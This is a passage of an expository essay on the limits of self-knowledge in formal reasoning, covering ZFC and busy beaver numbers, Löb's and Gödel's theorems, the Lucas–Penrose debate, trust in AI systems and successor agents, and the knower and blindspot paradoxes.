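ZFC therefore stops being able to determine busy beaver numbers somewhere between 6 and 215 states. The lower end comes from the proof of S(5), which uses no technique beyond ZF. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZFC fails by 20 states and PA by 10. After the latest results about six-state machines, Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* suggested that ZFC might already fail at 7, 8 or 9, but he told a commenter that he had no idea. The point where ZFC fails is fixed, but the discoveries of October 2026 lowered the known upper limit on it from 335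 to 215 states in ten days.

A stronger system can determine what these machines do. SnO2WMaN (2025), in *FFL Monthly Report 2025/10*, announced a formal proof in Lean that ZFC is consistent. This implies that a machine that stops only if it finds a contradiction in ZFC never stops. Lean can prove this because its axioms go beyond ZFC, so the proof is unlikely to reassure anyone who seriously doubts ZFC. Another machine can search for contradictions in the stronger system. For example, BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine for ZFC together with an axiom about very large infinite sets.

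A stronger axiom could also simply state the value of a single number. Oscar Cunningham observed that if some n-state machine stops exactly when ZFC is inconsistent, then PA together with the true value of S(n) proves that ZFC is consistent, in principle just by running the machine for S(n) steps. Adding the true value of S(215) as an axiom would therefore settle questions that ZFC cannot, but ZFC cannot determine what that value is.

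### Turing's and Feferman's hierarchies

A reasoner can also strengthen its axioms systematically. Koellner describes a series of systems that begins with PA. The next is second-order arithmetic, which adds axioms about sets of whole numbers and can prove that PA is consistent. Third-order arithmetic can prove that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and the series continues through set theory. Each system can prove a truth that the previous one could not, but cannot prove another truth that the next one can.

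In 1939 Turing studied a hierarchy of systems that adds as little as possible at each step. Adding to PA the axiom that PA is consistent gives a system T₁, adding to T₁ the axiom that T₁ is consistent gives T₂, and so on. Anyone who accepts PA as true has good reason to accept each of these axioms. Combining T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on gives the system T_ω, and adding the axiom that T_ω is consistent gives T_ω+1. The process can continue through larger ordinals.

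The trouble starts at T_ω. It has infinitely many axioms, so a statement that it is consistent has to refer to it through a program that lists them. Different programs can list the same axioms, and PA cannot always prove that they do. T_ω+1 therefore has many versions, depending on the program. Turing proved that if every whole number passes a test that a program can carry out, some version of T_ω+1 proves that they all pass.

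To prove a truth of this kind by Turing's method, the reasoner must already know that it is true. For Goldbach's conjecture, for example, one can write a program that lists the axioms of T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, while testing one even number after another. If the program ever finds a counterexample, it adds an axiom stating that the system it is listing is consistent. A system with that axiom proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if the listed system is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture is true. The next system has the consistency of the listed system as an axiom, so it proves Goldbach's conjecture immediately.

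But the program lists the intended axioms only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, the listed system is inconsistent, and so is the next one, which proves the conjecture only because an inconsistent system proves everything. So to know whether this step is safe, a reasoner has to know whether the conjecture is true.

Solomon Feferman extended Turing's result in 1962. Instead of adding an axiom that the previous system is consistent, he added axioms of roughly this form: if the previous system proves a formula for each particular number, then the formula holds for all numbers. With these axioms, every truth of arithmetic has a proof somewhere in the hierarchy, including statements that checking numbers one by one could not refute even if they were false. Reaching these truths still depends on choosing the right programs at the infinite stages.

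No program can make all of these choices correctly. If one could select only sound systems, and enough of them to reach every truth, another program could list everything those systems prove. That list would contain exactly the truths of arithmetic, and no program can produce such a list. A fixed rule for adding axioms just produces one larger formal system, which also misses some truths. The hierarchies replace the problem of proving a statement with that of recognising a safe axiom, which is in general no easier.

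### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel's disjunction of 1951 is that either human mathematicians can recognise safe axioms in a way that no program can, or some problems about equations in whole numbers are absolutely undecidable. Both could be true.

Suppose that every statement an idealised human mind could prove is true, and that some machine could prove exactly the same statements. By Gödel's first theorem, there is a true statement about equations that the machine cannot prove. The machine cannot prove the statement's negation either, because the negation is false and the machine proves only truths. The mind proves the same statements as the machine, so it can neither prove nor refute this one. So if the idealised mind is equivalent to a machine, some statement is absolutely undecidable.

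Koellner concludes that Gödel was right, at least in one sense, to call the disjunction a mathematically established fact. To make the argument precise, he uses EAT, a formal system with axioms for arithmetic, truth and what the idealised mind can prove. William Reinhardt had shown that the disjunction follows from these axioms. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner also proves the disjunction in another system, whose notion of truth applies even to statements about truth.

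The weak point is the idealised mind. EAT assumes that this mind knows every truth of elementary logic, although most of these are too long for any person to read. Koellner makes such assumptions to be as generous as possible to people who think the mind surpasses every machine, but he is sceptical about the terms of the debate. Real mathematicians make mistakes, change their minds and die, so there may be no definite set of statements that "the human mind" can prove. In that case, the disjunction is a theorem about an idealised mind that may not correspond to any real one.

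The set of statements a reasoner could prove is much better defined if the reasoner is a machine, at least one that works alone from a fixed start. If the machine has enough arithmetic and proves only truths, there are truths about equations that it will never prove, even after adding axioms by its own methods. Another reasoner might still prove them by accepting an axiom that the machine never would. Concluding that nobody could prove them would require assuming that all reasoners together are equivalent to a single machine that proves only truths.

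Reinhardt proved that, according to EAT, the idealised mind could not know itself to be any particular machine. He also proved that EAT is compatible with the mind being a machine, and Timothy Carlson later proved that it is compatible with the mind knowing that it is some machine, without knowing which one. Koellner therefore concludes that the assumptions in EAT cannot be used to prove that the mind surpasses every machine, which is what J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose tried to prove.

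A computer can read its own program and so find out exactly which machine it is. This is not a counterexample, because EAT assumes that the idealised mind knows that everything it proves is true. In a conversation recorded by Hao Wang, Gödel said that if a theorem-proving computer were equivalent to human mathematical intuition, then people either would not know exactly how it was specified or would not know that it worked correctly. A computer that has read its own program knows how it is specified, but if it proves only truths, it cannot prove that it does so.

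## Why a reasoner cannot prove that it is reliable

A machine that proves only truths cannot prove that it does so, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, let alone its soundness.

Gödel announced the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, wrote to him on 20 November that he had found a remarkable corollary, that consistency is unprovable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel had already found the same result and submitted it for publication.

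### The second theorem

Let Con be the statement "not Prov(0 = 1)", which means that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. An inconsistent system proves everything, including 0 = 1, so Con is true if and only if the system is consistent.

The first theorem shows that a consistent system cannot prove its sentence G. The argument uses only elementary facts about proofs, and the system can carry it out. Since G is equivalent to the claim that G has no proof, the system proves "if Con, then G", where Con is the statement that the system is consistent. If it also proved Con, it would prove G, so a consistent system cannot prove Con.

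For this to work, the system must be able to reason about its own proofs in general, which takes slightly more than Robinson arithmetic. Prov also has to meet three conditions, which Martin Löb formulated in 1955:

- If the system proves A, it proves Prov(A).
- The system proves that if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)).
- The system proves that if Prov(A) and Prov(if A, then B), then Prov(B).

Without such conditions, the theorem is easy to get around. Suppose we count a proof of a statement only if no shorter proof refutes that statement, as in Rosser's version of the first theorem. In a consistent system, this doesn't change which statements are provable. But the system has a short proof that 0 is not 1, and it can check that no shorter string is a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore not count, so the system can prove that 0 = 1 is not "provable" in this sense. This is not reassuring,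 because a longer proof of 0 = 1 could still exist.

### Löb's theorem

Self-trust is a reasoner's acceptance that whatever it proves or believes is true. A formal system with enough arithmetic cannot express this in a single sentence, because no formula in its language means "true", as Tarski showed. It can only express self-trust one statement at a time, in sentences of the form "if A is provable, then A".

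By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if Prov(A), then A" only if it proves A. For example, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" only if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture.

The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a system S proves "if Prov(A), then A". Let S′ be S with "not A" as an extra axiom. S′ proves that S does not prove A. If S does not prove A, then S′ is consistent, because deriving a contradiction from "not A" in S would prove A. This reasoning can be formalized in S′, so S′ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, S′ is therefore inconsistent, so S proves A.

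Suppose a system proves "if Prov(A), then A" for every A. By Löb's theorem, it then proves every A, including 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot trust itself completely. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states informally that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

ZFC comes close to proving its own consistency. It can prove that any given finite set of its axioms is consistent, and it can even prove that it has such a proof for every finite set. Anyone who trusts ZFC can conclude that all of these sets are consistent, and therefore that ZFC is, because any contradiction in ZFC would use only finitely many axioms. ZFC cannot prove this itself, because it cannot go from "ZFC proves this statement" to "this statement is true".

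### What a proof of one's own consistency would be worth

The missing proof is not a great loss, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent. Even if every consistent system could also prove its own consistency, finding such a proof would have a likelihood ratio of 1 for consistency over inconsistency and should not change anyone's credence. Given Gödel's second theorem, the ratio is 0, because only an inconsistent system has such a proof. A proof in ZFC of its own consistency would therefore show that ZFC is inconsistent.

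The theorem's more serious consequence is that a weaker system cannot prove a stronger one consistent. In the 1920s David Hilbert wanted to prove that all of mathematics about infinite sets is consistent, using only a small and uncontroversial part of arithmetic. Such a proof would have been good evidence because someone who doubted set theory could still have accepted it. But set theory contains that part of arithmetic, so it could repeat the proof and establish its own consistency, which the theorem shows no consistent system of this kind can do. Raatikainen concludes that Gödel refuted Hilbert's programme in its original form, although philosophers still dispute which parts of it were essential.

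### Where confidence in consistency comes from

The simplest reason to believe that PA is consistent is that its axioms are true of the whole numbers, and true statements cannot contradict each other. This reasoning is a proof in set theory, but someone who doubts PA is unlikely to trust set theory.

Gentzen's proof assumes less. He assigned an ordinal to every proof in PA and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would produce ordinals that decrease forever, which is impossible, so no proof of a contradiction exists. The ordinals he assigned all lie below ε₀, the first ordinal that comes after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA can prove that there is no endless decrease below each ordinal in this list, but it cannot prove the same for ε₀. Assuming that there is no endless decrease below ε₀ is the only step in Gentzen's proof that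 goes beyond PA.

Gentzen's proof leaves some room for doubt because it relies on the claim about ε₀. But it does more than restate PA's own assumptions. PA allows induction on statements of any complexity, while Gentzen's proof needs it only for simple statements that a program can check, though along a longer series of ordinals. A person might therefore doubt PA's kind of induction and still accept Gentzen's.

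There is no comparable proof for set theory with very large infinite sets. The evidence there is that the idea seems coherent and that nobody has derived a contradiction. The lack of a contradiction is stronger evidence the harder people have looked for one. Suppose that if a system were inconsistent, somebody would have noticed by now with probability 0.9. Then the fact that nobody has noticed a contradiction gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.1 = 10 in favour of consistency. For a system published last month, the probability might be 0.1, which gives a ratio of only about 1.1.

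Anyone who accepts Peano arithmetic (PA) has good reason to accept that it is consistent, and Feferman tried to work out what else such a person ought to accept. Raatikainen reports that Feferman used three quite different methods and got the same arithmetical theorems each time, which suggests that the result does not depend on the method. These theorems all belong to a single formal system, so they leave out some arithmetical truths. If Feferman is right, accepting PA does not commit anyone to those truths.

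### The Lucas–Penrose argument

A Gödel sentence is only as credible as the consistency of its system. A reader who followed Quine's proof of Gödel's theorem in 1940, and had a credence of 0.95 that Quine's system was consistent, should have had the same credence in that system's Gödel sentence. After Rosser found a contradiction in the system, both credences should have dropped to 0, even though the sentence itself looked as convincing as before.

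Alonzo Church made a related mistake. In July 1932 he wrote to Gödel suggesting that the incompleteness theorem would not apply to a system he had devised. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that this system was inconsistent. Church was right that the theorem did not apply, but only because it covers only consistent systems.

These cases are a problem for Lucas's argument that the mind surpasses every machine, which Penrose revived in 1989 and 1994. Step by step, it goes roughly as follows:

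1. Suppose that my mathematical reasoning is equivalent to some machine, and let F be the system of everything that the machine can prove.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence.
3. I can see that this sentence is true.
4. So I can do something that the machine cannot, and I am not equivalent to it.

The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam had already given in 1960, is that the third step requires knowing that F is consistent. Without that knowledge, I can prove only that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove this conditional too.

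Penrose's version assumes that mathematicians who used a system for human mathematics would know that it is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. If they knew that, they could infer that its Gödel sentence is true. But a mathematician could be equivalent to a sound system without knowing that it is sound. The philosopher John Searle defended Penrose against critics who he thought were appealing to unconscious knowledge. Raatikainen answers that the dispute is about whether anyone has this knowledge at all, conscious or not.

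In 1999, Storrs McCall tried to avoid assuming that the formal system F is consistent. If F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true but unprovable in F, and if F is inconsistent, the sentence is provable but false. Truth and provability differ in both cases, and McCall claimed that humans can see this while machines cannot. Raatikainen points out that any system with elementary arithmetic can prove the same thing.

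Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion in 1967. He argued that Gödel's theorems allow that I am a machine, but that if I am, I cannot find out which one. This seems too strong. As John Burgess pointed out, I might discover by observation, such as by examining my brain, that I am a particular formal system, without being able to prove it from self-evident premises. Gödel had allowed for something similar in his 1951 lecture, where he wrote that if a finite rule produced all the axioms evident to us, we could know only "with empirical certainty" that they were all true.

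Saul Kripke suggested why the limit is not so strange. A reasoner that wanted to find the program for what it can really prove would have to separate its real proofs from arguments it only takes to be proofs. That means finding all its own mistakes, which is hard for anyone.

### Machines that know their own code

Reinhardt and Carlson made Benacerraf's idea precise by treating knowledge as a formal notion with its own axioms. Under these axioms, the machine knows the truths of logic, the axioms of PA, and whatever follows from what it knows. If it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Everything it knows is true, and it knows this too.

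Reinhardt proved that such a machine cannot know its own code. Suppose it knew that program e lists exactly the statements it knows. As in Gödel's proof, there is a sentence G equivalent to "program e never lists G". The machine could then reason that if it knew G, program e would list G, and G would be false. Since it knows only truths, it could conclude that it does not know G, so program e never lists G and G is true. But the machine has now derived G, so it knows G, which is a contradiction.

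The machine relied on the premises that program e lists what it knows and that everything it knows is true. Carlson's result keeps the second premise and weakens the first, so that the machine knows only that it is some program. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) keeps the first premise instead. Its machine knows which program lists its knowledge. Everything it knows is true, but it does not know that this is so. It can still work out that G would be false if it knew G, but it has no general principle that rules out knowing something false.

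To build the machine, Alexander wrote down a set of axioms for each whole number n. One of them states that the machine knows a statement exactly if program n lists it. Some program lists everything that follows from these axioms, but in general program n lists something different, which makes that axiom false. By a theorem of Kleene's, there is at least one n for which program n lists exactly the consequences of the axioms for n. For that n, the axiom about the machine's code is true, and Alexander proved that the others are too. So we can know that this machine is reliable by following his proof, but the machine cannot.

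Alexander also considered several machines that know about each other. Suppose we rank them so that no chain of machines, each ranked below the one before, goes on forever. Then every machine can know the exact code of all the others, and know that each machine ranked below it knows only truths. If the ranking allows an endless descent, no such collection of machines exists, at least if the machines must also know some basic facts about ordinals. A machine can therefore know things about another machine's reliability that it cannot know about its own.

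### A theorem about accurate and trusted systems

A recent theorem turns this difference into an apparent advantage of humans over AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, which they first released in 2025, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. Their definitions of these terms are strict:

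- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, there is some chance that the system solves it too.

The proof uses a program built around the AI system, A. In the simplest version, A always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. The program runs A on the question of whether the program itself always stops. The program then loops forever if A answers yes and stops at once if A answers anything else.

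If A answered yes, it would be wrong. An accurate A therefore does not answer yes, so the program stops. People who trust A can conclude from this argument that the program stops, but A can never give that answer.

The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or run forever on some questions. It uses a program Q that takes two inputs, another program P and a supposed record of A's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops, Q runs P on the same two inputs and returns "Not" followed by P's output. Otherwise Q returns 0. If A is accurate, Q always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly judged that P always stops. But an accurate A can never reach that verdict about Q. If it did, Q, given its own code and the record of that run, would have to return "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible.

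Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other tasks, including checking whether a program ever does something harmful. One extension covers questions about finitely many cases, which incompleteness does not affect. If A is accurate, then for any time limit T there is a program with a short proof that it does not stop within T steps. But A has to answer "don't know" about this program unless A itself runs for nearly T steps. A could settle the question in principle, but not in practice if T is large enough.

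A can prove, as people can, that the program stops if A is accurate. People get further than A only because they also assume that A is accurate, which is all that trust requires by the paper's definition. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that people may trust a system because of incomplete evidence or a mistaken theory. If A is inaccurate, the program may loop forever, in which case people who trusted A will have "proved" something false, like a reader of Quine in 1940. Someone whose credence in A's accuracy is 0.99 is entitled to a credence of at least 0.99 that the program stops, but not to certainty.

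A cannot answer correctly by making the same assumption. If it assumed its own accuracy and drew the obvious conclusion, it would answer yes, the program would loop, and A would be inaccurate. One can train a new system to handle this program, but as Panigrahy and Sharan note, another such program can then be built around the new system.

The advantage depends on whether a reasoner is outside the program or is the one it consults, not on whether the reasoner is human. Suppose that the program puts its question to a mathematician called Alice instead of A, and loops if she answers yes. If Alice always answers and is never wrong, she cannot answer yes, so a machine that assumes this about her can prove that the program stops. A machine can also prove this when the program consults another machine, if it makes the same assumption about that machine. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not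 arguing for the strict superiority of human reasoning, and their theorem does not support Lucas and Penrose.

There is also a version of the proof for calibrated systems, since few people expect any reasoner never to make a mistake. If such a system answers "halts" with some probability p above 0, the chance that the program halts must be within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". This time the program queries A about itself many times to estimate whether A answers "halts" more than half the time. If the estimate is yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. The estimate is right with probability at least 0.99 unless A's true probability of answering "halts" is exactly a half.

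If A answers "halts" more than half the time, the program almost never halts. If A answers "halts" sometimes, but less than half the time, the program almost always halts. In both cases, A's answers are off by far more than 0.25. A also fails if it answers "halts" exactly half the time, because the estimation then rarely finishes. A calibrated system must therefore never answer "halts", so the program halts with probability at least 0.99.

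The theorem states that A always abstains on this program, but the proof only rules out the answer "halts". A could answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time and stay within the permitted 0.25. The main conclusion still holds because A never gives the right answer.

A more important reservation is that Panigrahy and Sharan require calibration on each program separately, whereas calibration usually concerns averages. About 70% of the statements to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a credence of 0.7 are true. Such a forecaster can still be badly wrong about one program designed to defeat it, so the theorem does not rule out reasoners that are calibrated on average, trusted for that reason, and as good as humans.

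### Approving a successor

It is also difficult for a reasoner to trust another that works the same way it does. In 2013, Yudkowsky announced a paper with Marcello Herreshoff in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, about an AI that considers building a successor or rewriting its own code. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve building agents very similar to itself, because the design then repeats like a pattern of tiles.

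Suppose an agent has to keep a simulated reactor below a certain temperature forever, and acts only if it can prove in PA that the action is safe. It considers handing control to a faster agent that follows the same rule. It knows that the successor will take an action only if PA proves the action is safe. To conclude that the action will be safe, and so approve the successor, the first agent must also prove "if PA proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, PA proves such a statement only if it already proves that the action is safe.

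The first agent could approve the successor by working out all of the successor's actions in advance, but then building a faster agent would have little point. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the difficulty is that the first agent must affirm in general that any judgement the successor might make is correct. An agent that considers rewriting its own code has the same problem, because it cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

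One solution is to give the first agent a stronger system. PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent is enough for the reactor, because if the reactor overheated after PA had proved that it would not, PA could also prove the overheating by calculation and would be inconsistent. But the successor then has a weaker system than its maker. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a sequence of agents in which each has to prove that the next one's system is consistent. An agent that starts with ten consistency axioms can pass control down ten times before it reaches plain PA, which cannot approve another copy of PA. Alexander's ranked machines have the same limitation, because every descent through the ranking must end.

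Another solution is to let the successor think but not act. It sends its proofs to the first agent, which checks each one before acting. *Paradoxes of rational agency* notes that the first agent then has to trust only particular judgements, which is easier to justify than trusting every judgement the successor might make. Mathematicians do something similar when they check an AI system's proof in Lean. The drawback is that the first agent has to check everything, and the successor can never replace it.

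Another approach is to change what counts as believing something. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents a logic of belief in which Löb's theorem cannot be derived. Its agents do not always know whether they know something, so the logic lacks the counterpart of Löb's second condition. This is a reasonable description of people, who are often unsure what they know. But the logic does not help an agent that acts only on proofs in PA, because PA meets the condition.

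Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it does not apply to reasoners who use probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this in *Understanding Trust* to study a weaker kind of trust, in which an agent trusts another, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify them. They consider agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses all of its future behaviour at once and its rewards depend only on how it behaves. But Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because there is no later decision for the agent to trust.

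For agents that make one decision at a time, Demski and colleagues must also assume that the agent's separate decisions fit together. This can fail. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It receives 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 dollars for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, and it would do better to modify itself. They call the assumption that rules out such cases "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They look for weaker assumptions, but present their results as preliminary sketches.

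Even if an agent could prove that its successor reasons correctly, that would not prove that the successor will succeed in the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that agents based on proof still have to assume initial probabilities about their environment. Any agent that learns from the results of its actions also has to assume that its memory of them is reliable.

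## Statements a reasoner cannot know or believe correctly

A reasoner can be reliable even if it cannot prove that it is. But a particular reasoner cannot be right about some statements, whatever it believes. Take any reasoner R, and let B be the sentence "R does not believe B". If R believes B, then B is false, so R is wrong. If R does not believe B, whether it rejects B or suspends judgement, then B is true and R has missed a truth.

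The medieval philosopher John Buridan gave the example "You do not believe this sentence", which *Buridan and Epistemic Paradox* (Burge, 1978) revisited. Call this sentence B when it is addressed to a reasoner R. B is false if R believes it and true if R does not, so R either believes a falsehood or fails to believe a truth. B has a truth value without contradiction in both cases, unlike the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which would be false if it were true and true if it were false. Anyone else who can find out whether R believes B can also find out whether B is true.

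R is in a worse position if it can observe its own beliefs. It notices that it does not believe B and concludes that B is true. But believing B makes B false, so R has to change its mind again. R can stop this by refusing to conclude that B is true. It then avoids a false belief but misses a truth that would be obvious to anyone else. *Mind and Paradox* concludes from such sentences that no cognitive system can hold all truths and no falsehoods. A finite reasoner could not hold every truth anyway, since there are infinitely many, but that does not explain R's failure with B, which is short and which R understands.

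### The knower paradox

If we replace belief with knowledge, we get a contradiction. Let U be the sentence "R does not know U". Gödel's numbering makes it possible to construct U in any language that has enough arithmetic and a formula for "R knows the statement with this number". Now assume three things about R:

- R knows only truths.
- R knows that it knows only truths.
- R knows whatever follows, by logic and arithmetic, from what it knows.

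The contradiction takes seven steps:

1. If R knows U, then U is true, because R knows only truths.
2. If U is true, then R does not know U, because of how we constructed U.
3. So if R knew U, it would also not know U. R therefore does not know U.
4. U is equivalent to "R does not know U", so U is true.
5. This proof of U relies only on arithmetic, logic and the principle that R knows only truths. R knows that principle, by the second assumption.
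6. R therefore knows U, by the third assumption.
7. But R does not know U, by step 3.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this paradox in 1960, using a sentence equivalent to "This sentence is known to be false". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, the simpler sentence U arose because later writers carelessly moved the word "not". In *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, Grim uses the paradox to argue that the idea of an omniscient being is incoherent. This argument depends on the three assumptions, and a defender of omniscience can reject one of them too.

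Which assumption fails depends on what "know" means. If R knows exactly what PA proves, then U is PA's Gödel sentence. In that case, if PA is sound, the first and third assumptions hold, but the second fails by Löb's theorem. Alexander's machine that knows its own code likewise knows only truths but doesn't know that everything it knows is true. With the everyday meaning of "know", the second assumption is harder to give up, because anyone who understands the word seems to know that nobody can know a falsehood.

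### Fitch's proof

Some truths are unknowable even though they don't refer to themselves. In 1963 Frederic Fitch published a proof that if there is a truth nobody ever knows, there is also a truth nobody could know. He had learned it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, later identified as Alonzo Church.

Suppose p is true but nobody ever knows it. Then the longer statement "p, and nobody ever knows p" is also true. Could anyone know the longer statement?

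1. Suppose that someone knows "p, and nobody ever knows p".
2. That person knows p, because knowing two things together includes knowing each of them.
3. That person also knows that nobody ever knows p.
4. People know only truths, so nobody ever knows p.
5. This contradicts step 2, so nobody can know the longer statement.

For example, the number of hairs on Gödel's head when he announced his theorem in Königsberg was either even or odd, and presumably nobody will ever know which. If it was even, then "the number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is an unknowable truth. Someone could have counted the hairs, but that would have made the second half of the statement false.

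So no reasoner can know every truth, unless there is a reasoner that already does. This claim is stronger than anything that follows from Gödel's theorems alone, but less important than it sounds. The fact about Gödel's hair was easy to find out at the time, but nobody can know both that fact and that nobody knows it. The proof is mainly a problem for philosophers who hold that every truth is knowable, as some logical positivists did. Timothy Williamson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, calls it "an embarrassment, not a paradox" for them.

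### Blindspots

The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls a statement a blindspot for a reasoner if it can be true but that reasoner cannot know it. "p, and nobody ever knows p" is a blindspot for everyone, while "p, and R does not know p" is a blindspot only for R. If R knew the second statement, R would know p, which would make the statement false. Another reasoner S can know it, because S can know p while R does not. S can tell R that p is true, but if R comes to know p, the statement is no longer true.

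Blindspots also depend on time. G. E. Moore pointed out that it would be odd to assert "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". Anyone else could say this about Moore without oddity, and Moore could later say it about himself in the past tense.

Sorensen used blindspots to solve the puzzle that led Kaplan and Montague to their paradox. A teacher tells her students that there will be a test on Monday, Wednesday or Friday, and that they will not know beforehand which day it will be. The students reason that it cannot be on Friday, because they would know by Thursday. They then rule out Wednesday, and then Monday, by the same reasoning. They conclude that the test is impossible, and are surprised when it takes place.

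Suppose Thursday passes without a test. The announcement now implies "the test is on Friday, and the students do not know that it is". This is a blindspot for the students, so they can no longer know that the announcement is true, and a test on Friday would still surprise them. The teacher's colleagues can know that it is true on the same evidence. If Sorensen is right, the students lose knowledge without forgetting anything or seeing any sign that the teacher is unreliable, and perfectly rational people with the same evidence can disagree.

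Michael Scriven argued in 1964 that even a predictor with all the data and computing power it needs cannot predict everyone. He imagined a person, Avoider, who wants above all to be unpredictable. Avoider has the same data and computing power as the predictor, so he can work out the prediction and then do something else. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that the predictor and Avoider each have to work through the other's calculation, so they cannot both have enough time to finish. A predictor with enough extra computing power could therefore predict Avoider, as long as Avoider did not find out the prediction.

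### Tarski's theorem and the ways out

The knower paradox is closely related to Tarski's theorem that a language with enough arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Suppose a formula True(x) in such a language did define truth. Then "True(A) if and only if A" would hold for every sentence A. As in Gödel's proof, we can construct a sentence L equivalent to "not True(L)". L would then be equivalent to its own negation, which is impossible. A richer language can define truth for a poorer one, as the language of set theory does for arithmetic.

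*Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes Kaplan and Montague's result as a generalisation of Tarski's theorem. A definition of truth has to work in both directions, from A to True(A) and back, but the knower paradox produces a contradiction without assuming that R knows every truth.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to divide language into levels, as Tarski did for truth. At level 0, R knows only statements that do not mention knowledge. At level 1, it can also know statements about its level-0 knowledge, and so on. "R does not know U at level 0" is then true, because it mentions knowledge and so cannot be known at level 0. R can know it at level 1 without contradiction.

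The drawback is that people have one word for knowledge and apply it to everything. It may also be impossible to tell a statement's level from its wording. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) imagines a candidate, Smith, who says that he has little confidence in anything the next Prime Minister says today. Smith doesn't expect to win, but he does, so his remark applies to itself, and its level would have depended on the election result.

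Another way out of the knower paradox is to change the grammar of "R knows". The paradox treats it as a predicate, which applies to the number or name of a sentence, and this makes self-reference possible. If it is instead an operator, which attaches directly to a sentence as "not" does, Gödel's construction of U fails. But a language in which knowledge is only an operator cannot express general claims such as "R knows something that S does not" unless it is extended.

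Grim argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that switching to operators is not enough to remove the paradox. Campbell-Moore points out that self-reference can come from the world instead of from grammar. In her example, adapted from Hilary Greaves, an insecure boss will promote an employee if and only if the employee's credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5. Describing this situation with operators requires adding the boss's rule as an axiom, and the same difficulties return.

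A third option is to limit closure, the assumption that R knows whatever follows from what it knows. Real reasoners often miss consequences, and even a proof does not always give knowledge, as in the encyclopedia's example of a student who includes a valid step only because of a lucky guess. But R can understand every step of the proof of U. Limiting closure therefore avoids the contradiction without explaining why deduction does not give R knowledge of U when it does give knowledge of ordinary theorems.

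### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Another approach lets some sentences be neither true nor false. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász objected that this leaves too many sentences undefined, including harmless ones, and proposed using probabilities instead. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, a 2013 notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

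Let P(A) be R's credence in the sentence A, where A may itself be about P. R's credences must be coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. For example, P(A) must equal P(A and C) + P(A and not C). Ideally, R would also know its own credences exactly, so that it is certain that P(A) lies between two numbers if and only if P(A) does lie between them.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why a reasoner R cannot be certain of every true statement about its own probabilities P and also be right whenever it is certain about them. Suppose R could do both, and let W be the sentence "P(W) is less than 1". If P(W) is less than 1, R is certain that it is, which makes R certain of W, so P(W) = 1. If P(W) = 1, R is certain that P(W) is less than 1, and since R is right, P(W) is less than 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

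Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept only one direction of the requirement. If P(A) lies strictly between two fractions, R is certain that it does, but the converse need not hold. Now let V be the sentence "P(V) is less than 0.3":

- If P(V) were above 0.3, R would be certain that it was, and therefore that V is false. P(V) would then be 0.
- If P(V) were below 0.3, R would be certain that it was, and therefore that V is true. P(V) would then be 1.
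- So P(V) must be exactly 0.3. R is certain that P(V) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and in every narrower range around 0.3, but it has a credence of 0.3 that P(V) is a tiny bit lower than 0.3.

There is no contradiction, because R is never certain that P(V) is exactly 0.3. V is still a blindspot for R. We can see that P(V) is exactly 0.3 and that V is therefore false, but R has to remain uncertain whether V is true.

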